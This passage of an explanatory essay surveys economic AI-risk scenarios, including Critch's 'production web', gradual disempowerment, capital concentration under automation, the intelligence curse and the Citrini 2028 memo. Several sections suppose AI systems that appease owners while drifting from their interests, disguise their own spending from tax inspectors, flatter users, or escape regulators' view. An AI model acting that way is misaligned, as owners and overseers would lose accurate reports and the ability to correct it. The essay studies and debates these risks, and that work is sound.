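But even one extra number can be a useful warning sign. In the rice example, average income is $500 whether the second person has $10 or $500, but the poverty rate is 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

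## Automated companies that crowd people out

An economy that sold nothing to people would score zero on McAllester's measure, but companies don't go by it and are free to buy from one another. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) told a story about automated companies that come to prefer each other's business, which he called the "production web". ("Multipolar" means that many institutions have powerful AI, not just one.) The story ends with human extinction, even though nobody in it wants to hurt people and nearly everyone is better off for a long time.

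### How the web forms

In the story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and tech companies turn it into assistants for managers. The assistants read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can also run their staff directly and handle some conflicts between employees. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

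Automated companies negotiate faster and can handle more deals, so they start to trade mostly with each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells this story with a steelmaker whose software requests iron ore prices from hundreds of suppliers. Most take hours or days to reply, because a salesperson has to check the stock and talk to a manager. A few have automated systems that reply in seconds. Delays cost money, so within months the steelmaker buys only from the automated suppliers, even though it has no policy against dealing with people.

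In Critch's version, companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a self-sufficient group. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, which can build almost anything if it has materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. This is a more believable closed loop than Alexander's steel and robot companies because it includes most of what heavy industry needs. The group also sells to people at very low prices, and the workers it replaces get generous retirement packages.

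Auditors then lose track of the companies, which switch to digital currencies because banks with human staff are too slow. The switch leaves no paper trail that regulators can follow. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone is sure which it is, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep people happy, so they do less and less for them. Eventually they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

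### Three versions with one ending

Critch told the story three times, changing who does what.

| | Management first | Engineering first | Banks adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First jobs to go** | Managers | Software engineers | Managers |
| **How the companies pay each other** | Digital currencies | Digital currencies | Automated banks |
| **Why regulators fail** | They can't follow the payments | They can't follow the payments | They demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom |
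| **Ending** | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

The engineering version looks closest to the present, since current models are better at well-defined tasks than at a manager's judgement. Critch thinks the order hardly matters, because competition rewards whoever automates the next slow step. If engineers keep their jobs for a while, managers lose theirs first, and vice versa. If human banks can't keep up, the companies bypass them or use automated ones.

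Critch compared this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps going no matter who carries out each part. Shutting down one dangerous company, or fixing its AI, may therefore achieve little, because a rival will take over what it was doing. He wanted researchers to make individual AI systems care about people, but also to find ways to ease the competition.

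The three stories are not evidence that their ending is likely, because Critch chose it each time. The step that leads to it, in which companies stop doing things for people, is also the least detailed part of each story. But comparing them does show that an explanation based on competition doesn't need a particular villain or order of events.

In a fourth, much faster version, software organisations that trade in their own currency give away houses, cars and yachts to discourage opposition. Within about two years, they are covering the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory builds five more a day until its resources run out. At that rate, one factory could become 60 million in ten days.

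### Cheap goods and antitrust law

Critch gives a legal reason why nobody breaks up the companies while it is still possible. US antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and price-fixing, relies on the consumer welfare standard. Under this standard, a court asks whether a company's conduct leaves buyers worse off, usually through higher prices, lower output or worse quality.

Suppose the web takes over most of the construction industry, and the price of a house falls from $300,000 to $100,000. Human-run builders go bankrupt, but the standard protects buyers, not competitors, and each buyer saves $200,000. A lawyer could argue that the companies might one day lose interest in selling houses to people, but that would be very hard to prove while they were selling people more houses than ever.

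This explains why antitrust lawyers might not act, but a state can also protect a river or an aquifer under environmental law, without showing that anyone was overcharged. In Critch's story, people go extinct because they lose water, land and air, so environmental law would have to fail too. He says much less about why it would.

Antitrust law could also hinder a solution. Suppose the directors of ten rival companies all think automation is going too fast and agree to slow down together. Competitors who agree to produce less are doing what antitrust law exists to prevent. Critch cited this law in the comments under his post to explain why company boards might fail to reach such a deal.

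### How the shareholders disappear

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, raised the most important objection in the same comments. Critch had loosely described each company's goal as "maximizing production", and Christiano asked why a company would have that goal if its AI served its shareholders. A company with a loyal AI would also automate everything, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then give the proceeds to its owners. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity.

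Christiano also asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. He thought the argument proved too much, because it seemed to apply equally to people. Human businesses compete, and those that produce the most gain influence. If competition alone could make an economy stop serving people, ours should have stopped already, yet most of what these businesses make still ends up as something somebody wants.

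Critch partly accepted the comparison. He didn't think people had mostly lost sight of their goals, but he thought they were on a slippery slope, and mentioned workers who feel used by their employers. His main answer was that loyalty comes in degrees. Even if an AI keeps 99.99% of what its owners want in each decision, the losses compound, and 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

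He also described how a board might let this happen. At first, the directors meet regularly with the AI chief executive and correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to make decisions without them. It may warn them that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop handing over decisions this way, but a board that stopped alone would put its company at a disadvantage.

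Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a textbook case of misaligned AI. He thought the story was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were disloyal in this way. The two disagreed partly about what counts as "misaligned", but also about what to work on. Christiano favoured research that makes each AI loyal, while Critch favoured research that helps companies and countries reach agreements.

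The argument from a million multiplications, like Alexander's hundred layers, depends on nobody ever correcting an error. A purchasing system that places an order every five seconds places more than six million a year, too many for any board to review. But the directors can tell the company to pay out $50 million in December and see whether the money arrives. That check wouldn't show them whether the company had drained an aquifer.

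Other commenters doubted that loyal AI systems would let this happen. One asked why the AI chief executives wouldn't notice the problem and start negotiating with each other on their boards' behalf. Carl Shulman argued that governments regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for much less serious reasons than human extinction. He thought that if their AI advisers were honest about the danger, a handful of great powers could force everyone to slow down. Critch, too, was uncertain about the outcome, and put the chance of extinction through this kind of race at 10% or more.

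### Two owners over fifty years

Critch had another answer that doesn't depend on disloyal AI. He argued that entities whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Like Alexander's automated charity, the entities that only seek resources can reinvest everything.

Suppose an automated fund and a family each start with $1 million and earn 10% a year. The fund reinvests its entire return, while the family spends two percentage points of its return and reinvests the other eight.

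| Years | Fund | Family | Family's share of the total | Family's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | 50% | $20,000 |
| 10 | $2.6 million | $2.2 million | 45% | $43,000 |
| 25 | $10.8 million | $6.8 million | 39% | $137,000 |
| 50 | $117.4 million | $46.9 million | 29% | $938,000 |

The family's share of the total shrinks slowly and would fall below 1% after about 250 years. But after 50 years, the family is 47 times as rich as when it started.

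Christiano made the same point with different numbers. He estimated that if one person saves 95% of their income and everyone else saves 99%, that person's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If they all earn the same return, the fall is just under a third, which makes his case stronger. He added that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

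Being 47 times as rich helps the family only if the prices of the things it needs don't rise even faster. Food prices might, if machines compete for land as they do in Korinek's model. Suppose the family spends $2,000 of its initial $20,000 budget on food, and that the whole price of food is rent on farmland, which rises in line with the combined wealth of the two owners. This is close to the worst case. After 50 years, the same food costs $164,000. The family can easily pay that, but food now takes 17.5% of its budget instead of 10%. After about 160 years, food would take the whole budget, and the family would have to start reinvesting less.

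For someone who owns nothing and lives on a fixed $20,000 a year, the same assumptions put the price of food above their entire income in year 27. Even in this unfavourable example, the difference in saving rates is too small to threaten people with capital for several generations, but it quickly hurts people with no stake in the growth. Christiano's loyal AI wouldn't help them, because it would be loyal to somebody else.

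Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when careless companies might gain a larger advantage. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency develops within one culture and makes that culture more productive. The easiest way for the other culture to keep up is to copy the group or invest in it, so companies run this way spread through both.

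Christiano asked what gave the efficient group its advantage, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest and use the best software. Critch thought the efficient groups would cooperate well because they wanted the same simple thing. Christiano answered that an American widget maker that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose money and do worse against its competitors. Critch replied that two companies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but companies owned by people can make such agreements too, so it doesn't explain why companies with no human purpose would win.

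### Owners who also breathe the air

Even a company that did everything for its share price might not be good for its shareholders. In a reply to Christiano titled *How exactly does the terminal goal of benefiting shareholders disappear*, a commenter questions whether companies have that goal today. A company whose shares you own could poison the place where you live, and you could lose more than you gain from the higher share price. It could trap and exploit its customers, including you. Or it could raise its own value by destroying a competitor whose shares you also own.

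In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales make a related argument against Milton Friedman. Friedman wrote in a 1970 article that executives should do what the owners want, and that owners generally want as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales agree about what executives should do. But shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for an electric car or free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want their company to do the same.

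In their model, a company can be clean or dirty. Being dirty earns more but does damage *d* to other people. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ, from 0 for someone who cares only about money to 1 for someone who counts other people's losses in full. A shareholder votes for the clean option if

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / *d*

Suppose a company makes $100 million if it is clean and $120 million if it is dirty, and being dirty does $50 million of damage. The extra profit is 40% of the damage, so anyone with a λ above 0.4 votes to be clean. If such people hold most of the votes, the owners do not want the company to maximize its share price.

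Friedman's followers reasonably reply that the company could make the extra money and let each shareholder spend it on whatever good cause they like. Packard, Mendenhall and Terjesen still defend this view of corporate social responsibility (CSR) in *When is CSR Theft* (2025). Hart and Zingales agree with it for charity, since shareholders can give money away as easily as a company can. They disagree when nobody can cheaply undo the harm. Their example is Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines that killers have used in mass shootings. Shareholders who object could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be more effective for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. The production web is an even clearer case, because shareholders could not use their dividends to restore a breathable atmosphere.

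Hart and Zingales assume that the damage falls on other people, so their shareholders vote for the clean option only out of concern for others. In Critch's story, the pollution harms the owners too. Suppose the $50 million of damage falls equally on 10 million people, at $5 each, and that all of them are completely selfish. An owner with a millionth of the company gets $20 from the extra profit and votes for the dirty option. An owner with a ten-millionth gets $2 and votes for the clean one. If all 10 million people held equal shares, they would vote unanimously for the clean option. When a few people own nearly everything, most of the victims have no vote, and the people who do have one gain much more from the extra profit than they lose from the pollution.

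Voting has other limits. Hart and Zingales suppose that people will pay full price for shares in a dirty company if they had no part in its decisions, so the share price won't show whether they object to what it does. They also describe how takeovers can push companies towards profit even when shareholders would prefer something else. A bidder could offer $110 million for the clean company, then make it dirty, which would raise its value to $120 million. Each small shareholder would sell because refusing alone wouldn't stop the deal.

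Shareholders do sometimes vote against their own financial interests. *The New Corporate Governance*, a later paper by Hart and Zingales, describes a dramatic increase in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, some of which may lower the company's value. But these campaigns rely on owners knowing what their company does, and in the production web even the directors don't know.

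### The story since 2021

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies ways that AI could harm whole societies, and places the production web among harms for which nobody in particular is responsible. A real example of such a harm is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion in minutes. People afterwards reversed the damage, which may not always be possible.

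They changed the companies' goals from just maximising production to a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. This is a better answer to Christiano than the ones Critch gave in 2021, because executives don't always do what is best for shareholders, and software that copied them would do the same. It could pursue market share even if nobody had told it to ignore the owners.

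The ending is also less certain, because people have to decide when and how to shut the companies down while depending on them for food and power. At best, the shutdown brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Critch and Russell compare people in this position to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees.

They propose an institution to watch over the "algorithmic economy" and check regularly whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. Companies might have to report how they use computing power, as they already report how they use money. That could have helped in the 2021 story, where regulators lost sight of the companies once payments moved out of ordinary banks. Somebody would still have to work out from a mass of computing records whether the companies were serving anyone.

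Later writers still use the story. Two LessWrong posts from early 2026, *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* and *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, link to the original. Grey and Segerie add a stage in which algorithms hire people through gig-work apps and direct them box by box, until robots can do the lifting. In their version, people don't revolt because houses and food get cheaper, several governments redistribute the wealth, and by the time people see the pattern, switching off the machines would cause immediate collapse.

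*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots come to own the economy. People befriend their robots, begin to see them as a slave race, and in many places give them legal rights. By 2030, robots are working for themselves, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They become the main producers and consumers. Share indices increasingly follow industries in which robots serve robots, landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops, and most people starve.

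Christiano's question mostly doesn't arise in this version, because many of the robots have no owner to betray. Murphy thought that machines could come to own a separate economy only if people chose to free them, and here people free them for decent reasons. The result is also harder to judge, because if the robots' defenders were right about them, the new economy would have many beneficiaries, though hardly any would be human.

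## What happens when the economy stops needing people

In Critch's scenario, companies stop serving people once they no longer need to keep people happy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on this step. It argues that economies and governments treat people fairly well largely because they can't run without them, and that this could change gradually as AI takes over the work. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power.

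### Choosing and being needed

People influence the economy in two ways, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit and implicit. Explicit influence is deliberate, as when shoppers boycott a clothing brand, nurses go on strike, or voters elect a government that bans a pesticide. Implicit influence comes from being needed, and it works even if nobody thinks about it. A bakery has to pay its baker to get bread. The baker spends the wages on rent, shoes and coffee, which gives other companies a reason to provide those things. The government taxes the baker's wages, so it gains from running a school that teaches future bakers to read.

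Explicit influence depends on implicit influence more than it seems. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to spend, which most people get from their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without implicit influence.

They report that US consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70% of GDP and that pay for work has stayed at about 60% for over a century. Pay's share may now be falling. Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the share of income going to owners of capital has recently reached 44% in American business outside farming, which leaves 56% for workers. Across the whole economy, the owners' share is lower and has risen less, so most income still comes from work. Consumer spending's share of GDP is a poor warning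 sign, because it could stay at 70% under full automation if a few very rich households did all the spending.

### Why companies would stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures to replace people with AI. One is competition, which also drives Critch's story. Another is that AI is easier to expand than a human workforce. Companies can copy a trained system, as owners copy digital accountants in Bostrom's economy, so investors will prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

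Taxes and regulations add to the pressure because they fall mostly on human workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts the tax on a worker at about a third of what the employer spends. Suppose a company spends $60,000 a year on employing someone, of which $20,000 goes to the government. An AI system that does the job for $45,000 saves the company $15,000, even though it costs more than the $40,000 the worker takes home. If the government taxes the extra profit at 20%, it collects $3,000 plus whatever tax the AI's supplier pays, instead of $20,000.

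The last pressure, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, starts before the AI is ready. If hospitals expect AI to read X-rays in ten years, they have less reason to train radiologists now, and students have less reason to apply. Ten years later there are too few radiologists, so the hospitals need the AI.

People might get little warning from wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. A restaurant with robot cooks can serve more tables, so it may pay waiters more as long as it still needs them. Once machines can do nearly every job, too many people compete for the few that remain, and pay falls.

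### Losing influence and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may even get richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into building computers that run calculations no human understands, for purposes no human has, and GDP would be very high. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, because people could no longer direct the economy towards anything they wanted.

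In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure basic needs. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, as in Korinek's model. Or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on, because people would be such a small part of the market. Some things could still be very cheap, so someone might have endless films and a devoted AI companion but struggle to pay for food.

Relative disempowerment isn't obviously bad. Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett points out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* adds that aristocrats were individuals, not a class with a single interest, and that some became industrialists and did very well. Those aristocrats could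 join the new elite by learning a new business, but if machines are better at every business, people can join only as owners.

### If people own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that this could be enough. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, as happens to the copied minds in Bostrom's economy. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

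One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputed the step about running costs, objecting that monkeys wouldn't be safe from humans just because humans had multiplied until they could barely feed themselves. The post's author replied that AI systems with nothing left over couldn't save, so people's spending would still decide what the economy was for. The commenter answered that some companies earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference despite competition, and AI systems could do the same. They could also disguise what they spent on themselves. If an AI running a haulage company bought more computing power, a tax inspector would find it hard to tell whether the company needed it.

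According to the post, there is also no apparent reason why competition would lead to AI systems owning capital. An investor can let an unsupervised AI make as much money as possible and still keep the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests one reason an owner might share it. An AI running a company may have goals of its own, and the owner of a successful company might offer it a "salary", meaning permission to use some of the company's assets for those goals. If this made the AI work better, other owners would have a reason to do the same.

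According to the post, the likely danger is that a small group of people ends up with nearly all the power. If AI does what its owners want, the post estimates that everyone being disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A few dozen people would control the leading governments and AI companies, and they would have good reason to make a deal because honest AI advisers could warn them of what was coming.

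A co-author of the paper answered that formal power doesn't always remain real power. English kings once decided what customs duties to collect and could spend the proceeds. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in it. Another commenter objected that this change was hardly gradual, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed. That is a good objection about kings, because they knew what they were losing and fought to keep it, but someone with a pension fund might not notice a similar loss of power.

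The co-author also argued that people who live on investments or state payments depend more on the state, because it has to enforce their property rights. The post's author asked why this would be any more true than it is today. A commenter replied that someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might.

### The reply's case against itself

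The post then gives the best case it can for the view it criticises. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. The AI systems don't seek power, but they have aims of their own. To stay competitive, people have to use systems that spend more than 99% of what they produce on their own aims and give people a tiny benefit. People adjust their beliefs to suit, and come to think they have no right to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. Those who disagree are less keen to start AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

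Leaders might fail to stop this because there are hundreds of them and they don't trust each other. To check whether a rival country's AI would keep a promise, a leader's own AI would have to inspect its code and training data, and the rival would fear that the inspecting AI was stealing secrets. The leaders would also find the loss easier to ignore than a threat of death, because they would be giving up most of what people could have done with the distant future.

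A second version assumes that companies know how to build AI that is honest and does what people want. The companies might still not sell it, because customers prefer to hear that they are right. Governments might prefer flattering advisers too. Eventually, even the companies' owners might have no AI system that would tell them they were making a terrible mistake.

The post describes these arguments as more convincing than expected, but still not very worrying. Employees would have good reasons to want honest AI for themselves, and a system that has to be honest about things people can check might well be honest about things they can't. Big cultural changes also often happen when an older generation dies, so these changes may take much longer if people live longer. One of the paper's defenders replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die.

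Another defender said that leaders might knowingly accept a bad deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, and then their AI does as it pleases. This would require many leaders to care very little about what happens afterwards, and those who cared more would need a reason to go along. The defender answered that people who take such deals gain power in the short term, so the others have to take them too or fall behind.

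### Who owns the capital now

If people own the capital, everyone might have a comfortable income, or a few families might have almost everything. Trammell and Patel expect something closer to the second. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim, in a 2013 book, that inequality keeps growing without strong redistribution because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. For example, a third hammer adds little to a workshop with two carpenters. As owners buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and the carpenters' wages rise.

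A robot that can also do the carpentry breaks this pattern. Owners can keep adding robots without running out of workers, so returns stay high and nothing pushes wages up. Then Piketty would be right, and wealth would matter far more than it does now. In 2023, the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half owned 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Much of what the poorer half owns is housing, which can't be used to build robots.

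The best investments may also be closed to ordinary people. Privately held companies owned 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now own 19%. One of the paper's defenders noted in 2025 that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

Suppose a country has 100 people and a total income of $6 million a year, 60% of it from wages. The poorer half earn a quarter of the wages and own 2% of the capital, twice the share of stocks that the poorer half of Americans own. Then machines take over all the work, and total income triples.

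| | Before | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $6 million | $18 million |
| Wages | $3.6 million | $0 |
| Average income | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Income of each person in the richer half | $101,040 | $352,800 |
| Income of each person in the poorer half | $18,960 | $7,200 |

People own everything in this country, and their average income has tripled, but the poorer half have lost more than 60% of their income. If the basics cost $15,000 a year, each person in that half needs another $7,800. Growth would eventually solve the problem, but the economy would have to reach more than six times its original size before 2% of it could cover the shortfall.

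Paying everyone in the poorer half $7,800 would cost the richer half 2.2% of their income. The payments would have to continue every year, though, and half the population would depend on them. The government could instead give the poorer half more capital. Raising their share from 2% to about 4.2% of all capital would also bring each person's income to $15,000.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly proposes that the state tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Once people had enough capital, they would no longer need yearly payments from the state. Trammell and Patel also consider a legal limit on how fast people could spend their wealth, because without wages, people who used up their capital might never recover, and their children might not either.

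### Whether wages really disappear

The example assumes that wages fall to zero, which Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) calls a knife-edge case. Workers' share of income could fall from 60% to 30% and stay there. For it to reach zero, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must grow faster than labour income forever. Sustaining that growth would be difficult if land ran short, or if machines went out of date so quickly that investors spent most of their money replacing them.

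Wages could also stay well above zero even as labor's share of income fell toward zero. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, and finds that wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. If replacing a worker would take $30,000 of computing a year, the worker could earn about $30,000. In an economy that had grown a thousandfold, such wages would be a negligible share of income, but they could pay for a decent life if food and housing stayed affordable. Trammell and Patel accept that wages might even be very high after full automation.

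Economic Forces' disagreement matters most for tax policy. If people still work, taxing capital can hurt them. Suppose investors will build machines only if they keep a return of 4% after tax. With a 50% tax on returns, a machine has to earn 8% before tax, so investors build fewer machines. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. Countries that taxed capital heavily to prepare for full automation could therefore lower wages while many people still lived on them.

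A different criticism is that AI systems might own the capital themselves. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, expects people's share to fall to roughly zero, for the reasons Millidge gave. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* cites the essay as an example of economists assuming that only humans consume and that property rights will last. It points out that ownership in practice often means a row in a database and a state willing to enforce it.

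By the same piece's calculation, an analysis that depends on ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, has only a 0.6% chance of being right about all ten. This is a fair warning about long chains of reasoning, but it applies equally to *Gradual Disempowerment*. The calculation also treats the assumptions as independent, but people are probably more likely to remain the main consumers if property rights survive, for example.

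### Taxing what machines earn

After full automation, redistribution would no longer discourage anyone from working. But Trammell and Patel expect it to be harder in another way, because owners can move their investments abroad much more easily than workers can relocate.

Suppose a company has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises taxes. The company keeps its existing factories in place but builds all its new ones in the other country. If it earns 5% a year and reinvests everything, it will take most of a decade for the low-tax country to hold twice as much of its capital as the high-tax one. If automation raises the return to 100%, it will take less than a year. Robots also don't need an educated workforce nearby, so the new factories could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

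A country might also have very little AI capital to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* contrasts the US, where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are based, with the UK, which would mostly be their customer. When a British company replaces its staff with American AI, much of the money leaves the country as a licence fee. The UK therefore has to find a way to get some of the profits before it can decide, as the US must, how to share them.

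Land can't move abroad, so taxing natural resources avoids this problem. But according to Trammell and Patel, such resources bring in only about 5% of the world's income, which limits how much inequality the tax could prevent. It could still do a lot for the poor. In the country of 100 people, 5% of income is $900,000, or $9,000 each. With what they would still earn from their other capital, each person in the poorer half would have nearly $16,000, enough for the basics, though the richer half would remain more than 20 times as rich.

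### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Even a tax as small as 2.2% could prevent mass poverty only if governments were willing to collect it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have historically served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If governments got their money from AI companies instead, they would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. Redistribution could even increase the government's power, because people would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

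This argument is often called the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. For example, parents may always prefer human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers might have less reason to pay for schools. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil brings in about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A government that relied on AI companies for that much of its revenue would be in a similar position to those two countries.

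The evidence from oil states is mixed. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

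*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, is wrong to say that most people in Oman live in abject poverty because the state doesn't need their taxes. Oman's rulers didn't need those taxes, but they built clinics anyway. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. AI could weaken that incentive by making revolt much harder. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that automated weapons wouldn't. AI surveillance might also find the organisers before a crowd gathered.

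Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some power even if the economy didn't need their work, because they could still do a lot of damage. AI might make this easier, for example by helping more people build biological weapons. They hope that a society could find a much safer way to share power. In a comment on their essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that viruses kill people but don't harm data centres, so they would become less of a threat as a state came to run on machines. The commenter added that the threat would also give such a state a reason to want fewer people around.

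Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, and its standard of living is among the highest in the world. But the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns that other countries might struggle to copy it, because Norway already had a stable democracy, working courts and an honest civil service when it found oil. Norway's government also still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, including taxes on workers. Even the worst oil states need people to run the wells and guard the rulers, so none of them shows what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

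Research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) supports Holden's point about timing. They found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for today's democracies, and it fits the most practical proposal in *Position*, that governments should start taxing AI while they still depend on their citizens. A later government could repeal the tax, but it would have to take the money away from people who were used to getting it and could still vote.

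## Rising output and falling household income

Governments might take decades to lose interest in people, but companies would notice much sooner if their customers ran out of money. Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, published on 22 February 2026, imagines how that could happen within about two years. It is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, though its writers call it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

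### How the layoffs spread

The trouble starts with software companies. AI coding tools get good enough for customers to threaten to build their own software, and one buyer uses that threat to get a 30% discount. The software companies respond by laying off staff and spending the savings on AI. Their customers are laying off staff too, and cancel the software licences for those jobs.

At first, profits, share prices and GDP all rise, as they would in a boom, but the people who lose their jobs have to take worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, competing with people who already drove for a living. They all spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue and protect their profits by replacing more staff with AI, in a loop that Citrini Research says has "no natural brake".

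Falling sales don't stop companies from buying AI, because AI saves them money. In the memo's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million its staff have lost, half goes to AI suppliers, whose sales to the company have quadrupled, and the company keeps the other half.

The slump then reaches the banks and insurers. Investors have lent billions to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Americans owe $13 trillion on their homes, and many of the safest borrowers were office workers who have now lost their salaries. The government needs to help more people just as its tax revenue falls 12% below forecast, and Congress argues about whether to tax AI.

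The memo calls the problem "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy". A cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does work that used to take 10,000 people in Manhattan, but it doesn't buy goods and services as those people did. In the memo, workers' share of GDP has dropped from 56% to 46% by 2028.

### The market on Monday

The memo came out on a Sunday. The next day, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Among the companies in the story, DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone lost at least 6%, and Uber, Mastercard and Visa lost at least 4%, Vlastelica and Ford report in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*.

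The sell-off had other causes besides the fictional memo. President Trump had just raised tariffs, and *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) mentions them before AI. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, but Anthropic had announced that morning that its coding tool could help modernise the old programs that run on IBM machines. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Fortune (2026), counted the memo as one of several causes. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first AI sell-off partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

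The falls in share prices show that investors were nervous about particular companies' profits, but they are poor evidence that investors expected households to run out of money. Someone could sell DoorDash shares because AI agents might find cheaper deliveries, which would save customers money.

### Citadel's reply

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a reply by Frank Flight two days after the memo. One of Flight's arguments is that AI makes production cheaper. If companies pass on the savings, prices fall and people can buy more with the same income.

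This works well for people who keep their jobs. The product manager in the memo has lost three-quarters of her salary, so prices would have to fall by 75% for her to buy as much as before. Her mortgage payment wouldn't fall, because she owes a fixed number of dollars.

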